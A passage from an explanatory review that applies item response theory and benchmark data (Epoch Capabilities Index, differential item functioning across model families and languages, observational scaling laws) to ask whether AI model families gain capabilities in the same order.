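The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a, which is a positive number:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination (a) measures how sharply success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. As ability goes from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above it, the success rate rises from 12% to 88% if a is 2, but only from 38% to 62% if a is 0.5. If a were very large for every item, each curve would become a step and the items would form a Guttman scale.

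To fit the model, researchers record which language models answered which items correctly, then find the values of θ, a and b that make those answers most probable. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they often set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted the two-parameter model to six benchmarks using the answers of 102 pretrained models. Many of the items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys.

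An item can also be a whole task, in which case P is the share of the task's questions that a model gets right. The formulas can then describe emergence points.

### The ability at which an item emerges

Suppose an item counts as having emerged once the success rate reaches p. The logit of p, written logit(p), is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for 50% and about 1.39 for 80%. For item j, with discrimination a_j and difficulty b_j, the two-parameter model gives

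logit(p) = a_j(θ − b_j),

and therefore

θ = b_j + logit(p)/a_j.

The right-hand side depends only on the threshold and two properties of the item, not on the family. So every family that starts below these ability levels must pass them in the same order as it improves, however much compute it needs.

The order can still depend on the threshold. Let item A have a = 2 and b = 0, and item B have a = 0.5 and b = −0.5.

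| Success rate required | Ability needed for A | Ability needed for B | Emerges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | B |
| 58.3% | 0.17 | 0.17 | Both together |
| 80% | 0.69 | 2.27 | A |
| 90% | 1.10 | 3.89 | A |

If models start to succeed on task B before task A but improve on B more slowly, two laboratories testing the same models could report opposite orders when one requires a 50% success rate and the other requires 80%. This can't happen in the Rasch model, because every item has the same discrimination, so raising the threshold increases the ability required by the same amount for every item.

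The shared order doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curves relating ability to success. If success on every item rises with the same ability, each item reaches a given success threshold at a fixed level of ability, and all model families pass those levels in the same order as their ability grows. This also holds for tasks that mix easy and hard questions, because an average of rising curves also rises.

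A single ability scale also implies a single order on multiple-choice tests. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fit a three-parameter model alongside the other two in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* The third parameter, c, is the chance that a very weak model gets the item right. The item then emerges at θ = b + logit((p − c)/(1 − c))/a. If c is 25%, a threshold of 80% requires a logit of 1.01 instead of 1.39, so a question with four options emerges sooner than an otherwise identical one without options. This shift is the same for every family, so the order is too.

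Relative thresholds do break the result, because the required score then depends on the highest ability each family reaches. Take items A and B again, with the threshold set at 80% of a family's best score on each item. One family stops improving at an ability of 3, with best scores of almost 100% on A and 85% on B. It crosses its thresholds at abilities of 0.69 and 1.02, so A emerges first. A weaker family stops at 0.5, with best scores of 73% and 62%. It crosses its thresholds at 0.17 and −0.52, so B emerges first. The orders differ even though both families moved along the same scale, so the lower agreement that Liu and colleagues found with relative thresholds does not prove that their models differed in kind.

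### Reversed models and reversed items

In the two-parameter item response model, an AI model with higher ability is more likely to get every item right. If one AI model is reliably better at some items and another is reliably better at others, a single scale can't describe them both. Many studies look for such reversals in the order of models, but these don't always imply a reversal in the order of items.

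Suppose one model scores 90% on plurals and 40% on translation, while another scores 80% and 50%. The order of the models reverses between the two tasks, but both models score higher on plurals, so the order of the tasks is the same for both.

Two models on the same ability scale can also do better on different items and still reach a given score on those items in the same order. On items A and B above, a model with an ability of 2 scores 98% and 78%, and one with an ability of −1 scores 12% and 44%. The stronger model scores higher on both items, but it does better on A than on B, while the weaker model does better on B. If the weaker model improved along the same scale, it would still reach 80% on A first.

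### A second ability

Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities. With two, the formula is

logit(P) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ measure how much the item draws on each, and d measures how easy the item is.

Let θ₁ be ability with language and θ₂ ability with code. Translating a word draws mostly on language (a₁ = 1.5, a₂ = 0.5), sorting a list draws mostly on code (a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 1.5), and d is −2 for both tasks. Two hypothetical families start with both abilities at zero, and so score 12% on each task. One trains mainly on prose and gains three units of language ability for each unit of code ability. The other trains mainly on code and gains three units of code ability for each unit of language ability.

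| Family and stage | Language | Code | Translating | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly prose, early | 1.2 | 0.4 | 50% | 31% |
| Mostly prose, later | 2.0 | 0.67 | 79% | 50% |
| Mostly code, early | 0.4 | 1.2 | 31% | 50% |
| Mostly code, later | 0.67 | 2.0 | 50% | 79% |

With a threshold of 50%, the prose family learns to translate before it learns to sort, and the code family learns them in the opposite order. The orders differ because the tasks draw on the two abilities in different proportions and the families develop those abilities in different proportions. If both families had followed the same path at different speeds, they would have learned the tasks in the same order, even with two abilities.

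Some pairs of tasks keep the same order whichever path a family takes. Suppose a third task, writing a program from a description in English, draws equally on both abilities (a₁ = a₂ = 1.5) and is much harder (d = −6). A model reaches 50% on it when its two abilities add up to 4. At that point, the model already scores at least 50% on both translating and sorting, as long as neither ability is below zero. Writing the program therefore comes last in every family, and only translating and sorting can swap places. This is a partial order, the medium form of the claim that families share an order.

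It is hard to tell how many abilities real benchmarks measure. When Hofmann and colleagues used one scale for all six benchmarks, it hid a decline in the Amber model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The score fell during pretraining, but Amber's estimated ability rose because the fitted scale gave more weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend. Within single benchmarks, however, allowing for two to five abilities didn't consistently improve the fit.

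Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used many more dimensions, between 8 and 128 depending on the benchmark. They chose the number by how well each version predicted answers it hadn't seen. They had between 1,823 and 5,000 models per benchmark, including many fine-tuned ones, which Hofmann and colleagues had left out of their sample of 102 pretrained models. That sample may be too small and too uniform to reveal the minor dimensions.

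Hardy and colleagues suggest that one ability may matter more than the others in language models, because these models all learn by predicting text from the internet. Even if it does, the other abilities could determine which of two similarly difficult tasks models master first.

### Testing the single scale

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZipBench*, checked whether models' actual answers come close to a Guttman scale, as part of a method for shortening benchmarks. For each of four benchmarks (MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and the common-sense tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande), they estimated the difficulty of every question and plotted the success rates of 20 models from the easiest question to the hardest. Every model did well on easy questions and poorly on hard ones, and the success rates of stronger models dropped at higher difficulty levels.

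This evidence supports a broad shared order of items. It provides little information about the order of individual pairs, because Huang and colleagues judged the fit from smoothed curves and didn't calculate a measure such as Loevinger's H. A moving average over a few hundred questions can fall steadily even if each model ranks the questions within that stretch differently. Huang and colleagues describe a failure of the single scale as two models with equal scores solving entirely different questions, and they saw no such case. But answers can depart a long way from a single scale without being that extreme.

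Medical exams provide some exceptions to the smooth decline. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on 1,100 medical questions grouped by difficulty. Most models scored lower on harder questions, as a single scale predicts. One version of Mistral 7B, for example, scored 73.1% on the easiest group and 2.6% on the hardest. But for some models the order partly reversed. OpenAI's codex-mini scored 88.5% on the easiest group and 98.1% on the next, and a small CodeLlama model scored 9.6% on easy questions and 13.7% on medium ones. The CodeLlama scores are so low that they may reflect replies in the wrong format rather than medical ability, because the test counted any reply other than a single letter as wrong.

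On the same exams, GPT-5 ranked first overall and Kimi-k2 twelfth, but Kimi-k2 was about one standard deviation ahead of GPT-5 on communication skills. This reversal suggests that the exams measure more than one ability, though only 31 communication questions passed the researchers' check that they measured the same thing.

### Equal totals, different answers

In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined far more data, using the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. They studied which questions each model solves and how this affects the order of models. They didn't estimate a separate order of questions for each model family.

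A version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 questions correctly and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 3,239. On 2,158 questions, one model was right and the other was wrong. On a perfect Guttman scale, that number would have been 14. If their answers had been unrelated, the expected number would have been about 2,830, so the pair is much closer to unrelated answers than to a Guttman scale. However, the researchers chose the pair as an illustration, and chance alone produces many such differences even when the Rasch model is exactly right, so differences that follow a pattern are better evidence against a single scale.

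In one such pattern, a question's difficulty depends on whether its correct answer is "Yes" or "No". Web of Lies is a BBH task in which the model works out whether someone is telling the truth. A model called BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite, so the easier questions for one model were the harder ones for the other. The obvious explanation is that BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No", in which case the reversal isn't evidence about their ability to reason.

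To study such patterns, the researchers placed models and questions on a two-dimensional map. Their formula extends the Rasch model by lowering the chance of success as the distance between a model and a question grows. Questions whose answer was "Yes" clustered together, as did those whose answer was "No". The clustering score for these yes-or-no questions was 0.96, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means that all of a question's nearest neighbours share its answer. The score fell to 0.37 when the researchers added a term for each model's tendency to do better on questions with a particular answer, and to 0.11 when they let that tendency vary by task.

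The scoring method contributes to the clustering. A separate experiment with 18 models and four benchmarks kept the prompt the same but scored answers in two ways, using the probabilities that a model assigned either to the option labels, such as "(B)", or to the full text of the options. Questions with the same answer clustered more strongly when the scoring used labels.

Answer format doesn't explain all the differences between models. In a sample of 100 models, the map still improved predictions of unseen answers after the researchers accounted for each model's tendencies on every task and answer. Models within the same family also differ. Two models based on Llama 3 70B had totals seven correct answers apart, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. Fine-tuning can evidently change which questions a model solves while barely changing its total score.

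### Questions that favour a family

Families may still differ in ways that go beyond the differences between individual models. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when an item is harder for one group of test-takers than for another of equal ability. Zheng and Yang sorted models by name into five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) and looked for DIF among them by adding a term, δ, to the multidimensional formula. This term is positive if a question is easier for a family than its models' abilities would predict.

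A term like this can change the order of items even when there is only one ability. In the Rasch model, item j would emerge in family f at

θ = b_j − δ_jf + logit(p),

which now depends on the family. Suppose two items have difficulties of 0 and 0.3. A family with no DIF learns the easier one first. In another family, the first item is 0.2 harder than usual and the second 0.2 easier, so their effective difficulties are 0.2 and 0.1, and the order reverses. If the items had started a full unit apart, the same DIF would have left their order alone.

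Zheng and Yang's main test concerns the order of models. They split the accounts that had uploaded the models in half. Using the models from one half, they selected the 50% of questions with the least family DIF, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. They then rescored the models from the other half on only these questions, and repeated the process with the halves swapped.

The overall rankings barely changed. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was at least 0.900 on every benchmark. The order of models with close scores was much less stable. The table shows how often two models from different families changed places when they started within one percentage point of each other. For comparison, the last column shows the typical result for random selections of questions with the same size and mix.

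| Benchmark | Tau, all models | Near ties reversed, low-DIF questions | Near ties reversed, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 0.915 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On the first four benchmarks, ranking models on low-DIF questions reversed the order of far more nearly tied pairs than ranking them on random questions did. Family differences explain only part of this, because pairs from the same family also reversed more often, by about 10 percentage points. For pairs from different families, the excess was 7 to 18 points larger. No family gained consistently across benchmarks.

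Some questions seem to favour particular model families. Zheng and Yang estimated family DIF separately in the two halves and compared the fifth of questions with the most DIF in each. Between 31.5% and 38.5% of these questions appeared in both sets, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and the halves often agreed on which family had the advantage. Zheng and Yang also had two language models compare 250 high-DIF questions with similar low-DIF ones, but no feature of their content reliably distinguished the two groups.

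WinoGrande shows why the two orders need separate tests. Its item differences were as repeatable as those of most other benchmarks, but removing the questions with the most DIF reversed no more near ties than removing questions at random. Different questions can be hard for different families without much effect on the ranking of models.

These DIF estimates probably understate how much the order of questions varies between families. Zheng and Yang first adjusted for many dimensions of ability, so a family that is simply better at code than at language wouldn't show DIF on coding questions. But that family could still learn to sort before translating, as in the invented example. A more direct test would estimate each question's difficulty separately for each family, without that adjustment, and count the inverted pairs.

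### Translated questions

Dhar and colleagues ran this kind of test across languages instead of model families. They gave about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, the same questions in several languages. The questions came from two benchmarks. MGSM has 250 math word problems in 11 languages. Global MMLU has exam questions in several subjects, and they used 400 of these in each of seven languages. They estimated the difficulty of every question separately in each language, so their results concern the difficulty order of individual questions.

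On MGSM, the rank correlation between two languages' orders of question difficulty averaged 0.498. By the earlier approximation, about a third of question pairs switch order when the language changes. The correlation was 0.718 for German and Russian (about 24% of pairs switch) and 0.190 for French and Telugu (about 44%). Random error in these estimates, which are based on roughly 100 models, probably makes the agreement look somewhat lower than it is.

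Models can do worse overall in one language than in another even if the questions keep the same order of difficulty. To separate this overall gap from shifts in particular questions, Dhar and colleagues aligned each language's scale with the English one, using the questions whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. After this adjustment, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8% of those in Global MMLU were significantly easier or harder than in English. The average shift on MGSM was 1.14 units, which would change a model's chance of solving a problem from 50% in English to about 76% or 24%.

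The shifts were most common in Swahili, though on MGSM they were equally common in Telugu. The order of questions changed less in science and medicine than in business, the humanities and the social sciences. Two developers who tested the same model in different languages could therefore report different orders.

Tasks made up of many questions should keep their order better than single questions because independent shifts in the questions' difficulty largely cancel out. Phases of training are steadier than individual skills for the same reason. But shifts that affect a whole subject wouldn't cancel out. If a model's training data included little Swahili text about law, for example, all the law questions might become harder together, and law could move later in the order.

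## What benchmark scores across AI companies show

The leading AI companies and independent testers publish many benchmark scores for finished models. These scores show how much of the difference between models one general ability explains and, in a few cases, which of two benchmarks a company's models passed first. But most analyses of the scores rank models, so they give only indirect evidence about the order in which models pass benchmarks.

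### One scale for models and benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which applies the two-parameter formula of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The formula gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope (its discrimination).

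Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they took. Epoch AI sets the index's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so a gap of one or two points between models may be noise.

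Sorting the benchmarks by D gives the order in which models should reach 50% on them. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, comes early, followed by VPCT, a test of physical reasoning from pictures, and later by FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. At other thresholds, the order also depends on the slopes and may change, but it is still the same for every company, as derived in the previous section.

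That shared order follows from the formula, so it isn't evidence that the models gain abilities in the same order. If one company's models gained abilities in a different order, the index would still assign them the shared order. The difference would appear only as prediction errors, with scores higher than predicted on some benchmarks and lower on others.

The predictions explain an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the errors vary with the company that made the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic put more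 effort into code and Google DeepMind more into images.

The order is least certain for the hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on the newest ones, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how hard these tests are. A new benchmark can move down the difficulty order once stronger models have taken it.

### How much a general factor explains

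Epoch AI has also measured how similarly benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's account swaps the last two figures, presumably by mistake.) By the earlier approximation, two benchmarks in the same category rank about 20% of model pairs in opposite orders, and two in different categories about 25%. A mathematics test therefore predicts how models rank in coding nearly as well as a second coding test would.

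Much of this agreement may come from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch cautions that almost any benchmark will rank models from very different years in the same order. One of its benchmarks, METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Suppose two benchmarks cover an old and a new generation of equal size, and every new model beats every old one on both. Even if the benchmarks ranked the models within each generation at random, their correlation would be about 0.75. So a median of 0.73 doesn't show that benchmarks rank models of the same age similarly, which is what matters when comparing today's companies. Some of the correlations also come from very few models, since Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks.

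In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove the effect of time. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is called the first component. For 19 models with scores on five well-known benchmarks, it accounted for 90% of the variation, and for 77% after Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time. Models that scored above the trend on one benchmark therefore tended to score above the trend on the others.

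Model size is another possible cause of the general factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed a public leaderboard of open models and concluded that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. Large models outperform small ones at nearly everything, so any sample that mixes the two will produce a strong general factor.

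Earlier studies disagree about how many factors underlie benchmark scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one general factor that explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) had found three, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Kearns objects that neither analysis accounted for model size, and proposes a statistical model in which size raises several separate capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. It fitted the leaderboard data better than an ordinary factor model. If Kearns is right, several abilities can look like one when the sample contains both small and large models, which may help explain the disagreement. Two companies' models of the same size could still have those abilities in different proportions, so each company's models could become able to do some tasks in a different order.

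### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component, a general factor, captures about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A weaker pattern remains after this factor is removed.

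The second component has positive weights on tests where a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer or doing office tasks. It has negative weights on video understanding, VPCT and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Epoch therefore named the component "Claudiness".

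The second component was only slightly larger than the one in random data of the same shape, so its statistical significance is borderline. Epoch also had to estimate missing scores from the five models with the most similar results, which probably made the benchmarks look more alike than they are. The errors that Ho and colleagues found show the same pattern, with Claude strong on code and weak on images, but they come from much the same data, so they aren't separate confirmation.

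### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch offers two explanations for the strength of the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each needs its own work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers fund work on all of these abilities.

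Benchmark tables would look much the same whether the order in which models pass benchmarks is something companies can't change or a result of how they spend their money. If it results from spending, the order would be similar across companies only while they had similar priorities, and a developer with unusual customers could produce a different one.

Training an AI system on one task has sometimes produced skill at only that task and sometimes at many. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks at once. Epoch sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger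 evidence, but it isn't decisive, because training on one industry's tasks might help with many others.

Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has trained for. Scores that followed the general factor would support the deep view, while a result in which models that are strong elsewhere did no better than weak ones would support the contingent view. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make failures to generalise seem more common than they are.

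### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer found that the general factor explains less of the difference between newer models, as we would expect if companies' priorities are diverging. On the five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. On four of the benchmarks, it fell to 64% after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, as companies turned to mixtures of experts, long reasoning, tools and extra training on code.

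The last figure is of little use because it comes from only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component reached 64% about one time in 20. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The fall from 92% to 77% has better support, but it compares two groups of seven models. It could also have happened without any specialisation, because as the best models approach full marks on a benchmark, the differences between their scores shrink and random error makes up more of those differences.

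Krakauer also reports that most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively once the general factor is removed, and infers that models gain in some areas at the expense of others. The average correlation was −0.24. But when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a general factor, as these did, removing it forces the average to about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pairs that remain positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53). Krakauer's significance tests did not confirm a second factor in any period.

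### Four axes for models and people

The clearest reversals are between AI models and humans. Most people score almost perfectly on VPCT and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, but close to chance on GPQA. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale of difficulty can fit both them and humans. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score about 25%, skilled people without specialist training score 22%, while the best model scores about 95%.

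A September 2026 version of the Epoch index scores AI models and groups of people on four abilities instead of one: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering tests. The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but on fluid intelligence they were probably between average people and experts.

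The data behind this are sparse. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. At first, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. The runs produced the same set only after the modellers assumed that experts are at least as good as less expert people on every axis, and that each release in a company's line of models tends to improve on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The legacy axis is partly an artefact, because nobody has given recent models the tests that best define it.

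Four axes predicted held-out scores far better than one, but the data included human results, so this doesn't show how many axes the AI models alone would need. People master visual puzzles before graduate science, while many models do the reverse, so the tasks alone don't determine the order. If models from different companies share an order, it is because they learn in similar ways.

### Opposite orders at two companies

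Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, with an ECI of 152, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, with an ECI of 155. The scores below come from Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2*, which compares the model with its rivals.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91% | 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 77% |
| Chess Puzzles | 48% | 14% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 37% | 46% |
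| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 32% | 5% |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | 23% | 22% |

The contrast between mathematics and software is the one that fits "Claudiness", but the order is the same for both models under any common threshold. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored much higher on SWE-bench Verified than on FrontierMath Tier 4. At a 50% threshold, for example, both had passed SWE-bench Verified but not FrontierMath Tier 4. The order differs only if each benchmark has its own threshold. With 75% for software and 30% for mathematics, GPT-5.2 had passed only the mathematics test and Claude Opus 4.5 only the software test. Such a case is easy to produce by choosing thresholds after seeing the scores, and a three-point gap on the roughly 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified could easily be chance.

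Chess and factual knowledge provide a better example. GPT-5.2 reached 40% on the chess puzzles but not on SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 did the reverse. The margins on chess are large, and an OpenAI model from October 2025 also scored 48% on the puzzles. The order is therefore reversed between two models with similar overall ability. It may not be reversed across the companies' full release histories, because an earlier OpenAI model could have passed 40% on the factual questions before GPT-5.2 fell below it.

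The two models' scores put the six benchmarks in mostly the same order, with graduate science first and software second in each model. Three of the 15 pairs were reversed: chess and factual questions, the mystery puzzles and chess, and the mystery puzzles and FrontierMath. For the two pairs that include the mystery puzzles, no single threshold separates the benchmarks in both models.

The gap in mathematics soon closed. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to the news site ProPakistani, which cited Epoch's results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% for the company's own September model. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 5% about seven months before Fable 5, so the rise removed a weakness that was part of what defined Claudiness. The scores alone don't show whether the cause was contingent (new work on mathematics at Anthropic) or deep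 (a general rise in ability).

Epoch also calculates its index separately for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model scored a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software. OpenAI had therefore reached 170 in mathematics but not 167 in software, and Anthropic had done the reverse. At 14 points a year, the three-point gap in software equals about two and a half months of progress, so each company could soon pass the score it had missed.

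*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) found much the same with the next OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The model came first overall on the paper's 206 tasks from 11 professional fields but did badly at software engineering.

Which company is ahead overall depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch put GPT-6 Astra two points above Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which uses different tests and its own scale, put it five points below. For the companies' next models, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead on agentic scientific work, building 3D scenes and robotics, and Claude Fable 5.2 ahead on physics reasoning and HLE-Diamond, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A year earlier, Claude had been strong in agentic work and weak in theory,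 so a company's profile in one year is a poor guide to how its models will do in the next.

### Real work

If ECI described a model completely, two models with the same ECI would get the same score on any task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's employees do. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

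*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% in an earlier round in October. The score is the share of checklist items that a model's work satisfies, using the checklist for judging an employee's work. The tie agrees with the index, which put the two models only two points apart. But the tasks come from a single organisation and fall into only five categories, and models with equal averages can have different strengths.

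By contrast, the gap between models is large on paid freelance projects. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5's work was at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of projects, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 led by only one point on the Epoch index, but that lead was over GPT-5.5 Pro, a different version of the OpenAI model, so the comparison between the two gaps is approximate.

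One model can outperform another in this way even if the order of difficulty of the tasks is the same for both. In October, Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that needed judgement. Finer comparisons won't be possible until models pass more of the tasks. By October, a model had met the standard for employees on only one task, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Epoch removed the task from the test and began to automate it.

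## Whether model families differ only in efficiency

Some developers get more ability out of the same amount of training compute than others. If model families differed only in this way, a less efficient family would gain its abilities later than an efficient one but in the same order. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes something close to this, with families sharing a small set of underlying abilities and varying only in how efficiently they convert compute into them.

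### Observational scaling laws

Researchers usually find a scaling law by training one family of models at several sizes. Ruan and colleagues instead used existing models' scores on eight benchmarks, which is why they call their law observational. The scores covered 77 base models (models with no post-training) from 21 families. Most of the families, including Llama, were general-purpose, but StarCoder specialised in code and Phi was trained on synthetic text (text written by other models).

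In simplified notation, the core of their hypothesis is two equations:

S = g_f log C + h_f

logit(Y_j) = w_j · S + b_j

- S is a short list of a model's abilities, and C is its training compute.
- g_f and h_f are lists that give family f's rate of improvement and its starting level in each ability.
- Y_j is the success rate on task j.
- w_j shows how much the task draws on each ability, and b_j shows how easy it is. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

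The second equation has the same form as multidimensional item response theory. It doesn't depend on the model family, so two models with the same abilities should get the same score on every task.

Ruan and colleagues estimated the abilities by applying principal component analysis to the benchmark scores. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. They interpret the three components as general ability, reasoning (mainly mathematics and code) and programming. Within each family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9.

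That fit is less impressive than it sounds, because most open families have only three to five sizes. With three evenly spaced sizes, a straight line still has an R² of 0.92 when one step up in size brings three times the gain of the other. If the first component is largely a stand-in for model size, as Kearns argues, we should also expect it to track compute closely.

The predictions are better evidence. Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B (a quarter of that for arithmetic) and predicted how stronger models would do on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. The estimated abilities predicted these scores much better than compute did. Forecasts they published in May 2024 also held up for later models, including Llama 3.1 405B. These results support the second equation, the shared link between abilities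 and tasks, more than any particular view of how families differ.

### One efficiency or several

The equations give the compute at which family f reaches a success rate p on task j:

log C = (logit(p) − b_j − w_j · h_f) / (w_j · g_f)

Because g_f and h_f are lists, a family can be efficient at gaining one ability and inefficient at gaining another. Two families can therefore gain the same abilities in opposite orders, as the invented prose and code families did. The claim that families differ only in efficiency implies a shared order only if each family has a single efficiency for all abilities.

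Suppose an ordinary training recipe needs 10²² operations before a model can answer a set of history questions and 3 × 10²² before it can write short programs. Other recipes need fewer operations for the same abilities.

| Recipe | History multiplier | Programs multiplier | History emerges at | Programs emerge at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 10 × 10²¹ | 30 × 10²¹ |
| Better at everything | 10 | 10 | 1 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²¹ |
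| Much better at code | 2 | 10 | 5 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²¹ |

The second recipe changes only when the abilities arrive, while the third improves both and also changes which arrives first. Programs originally needed 3 times as much compute as history. The third recipe reduced the compute needed for both, but the factor of reduction was 5 times as large for programs as for history. A recipe reverses the order of two tasks only if this difference in improvement is larger than the original gap. If programs had needed 100 times as much compute as history, the third recipe would not have changed the order.

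The order in which a model family gains capabilities can be predictable even when it differs from the order in other families. Ruan and colleagues found that success on tests of AI agents depended heavily on programming ability. If so, a family that is unusually good at code should become useful as an agent earlier than other families, and an outsider could predict this from the scores of its small models.

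### Sloth

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, allow families to differ in fewer ways. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, their formula for skill k is

skill = a_fk + β_k1 log N + β_k2 log D + β_k3 log N log D.

Only the first term depends on the family. Each family has a fixed advantage or disadvantage in each skill, but all families improve at the same rates.

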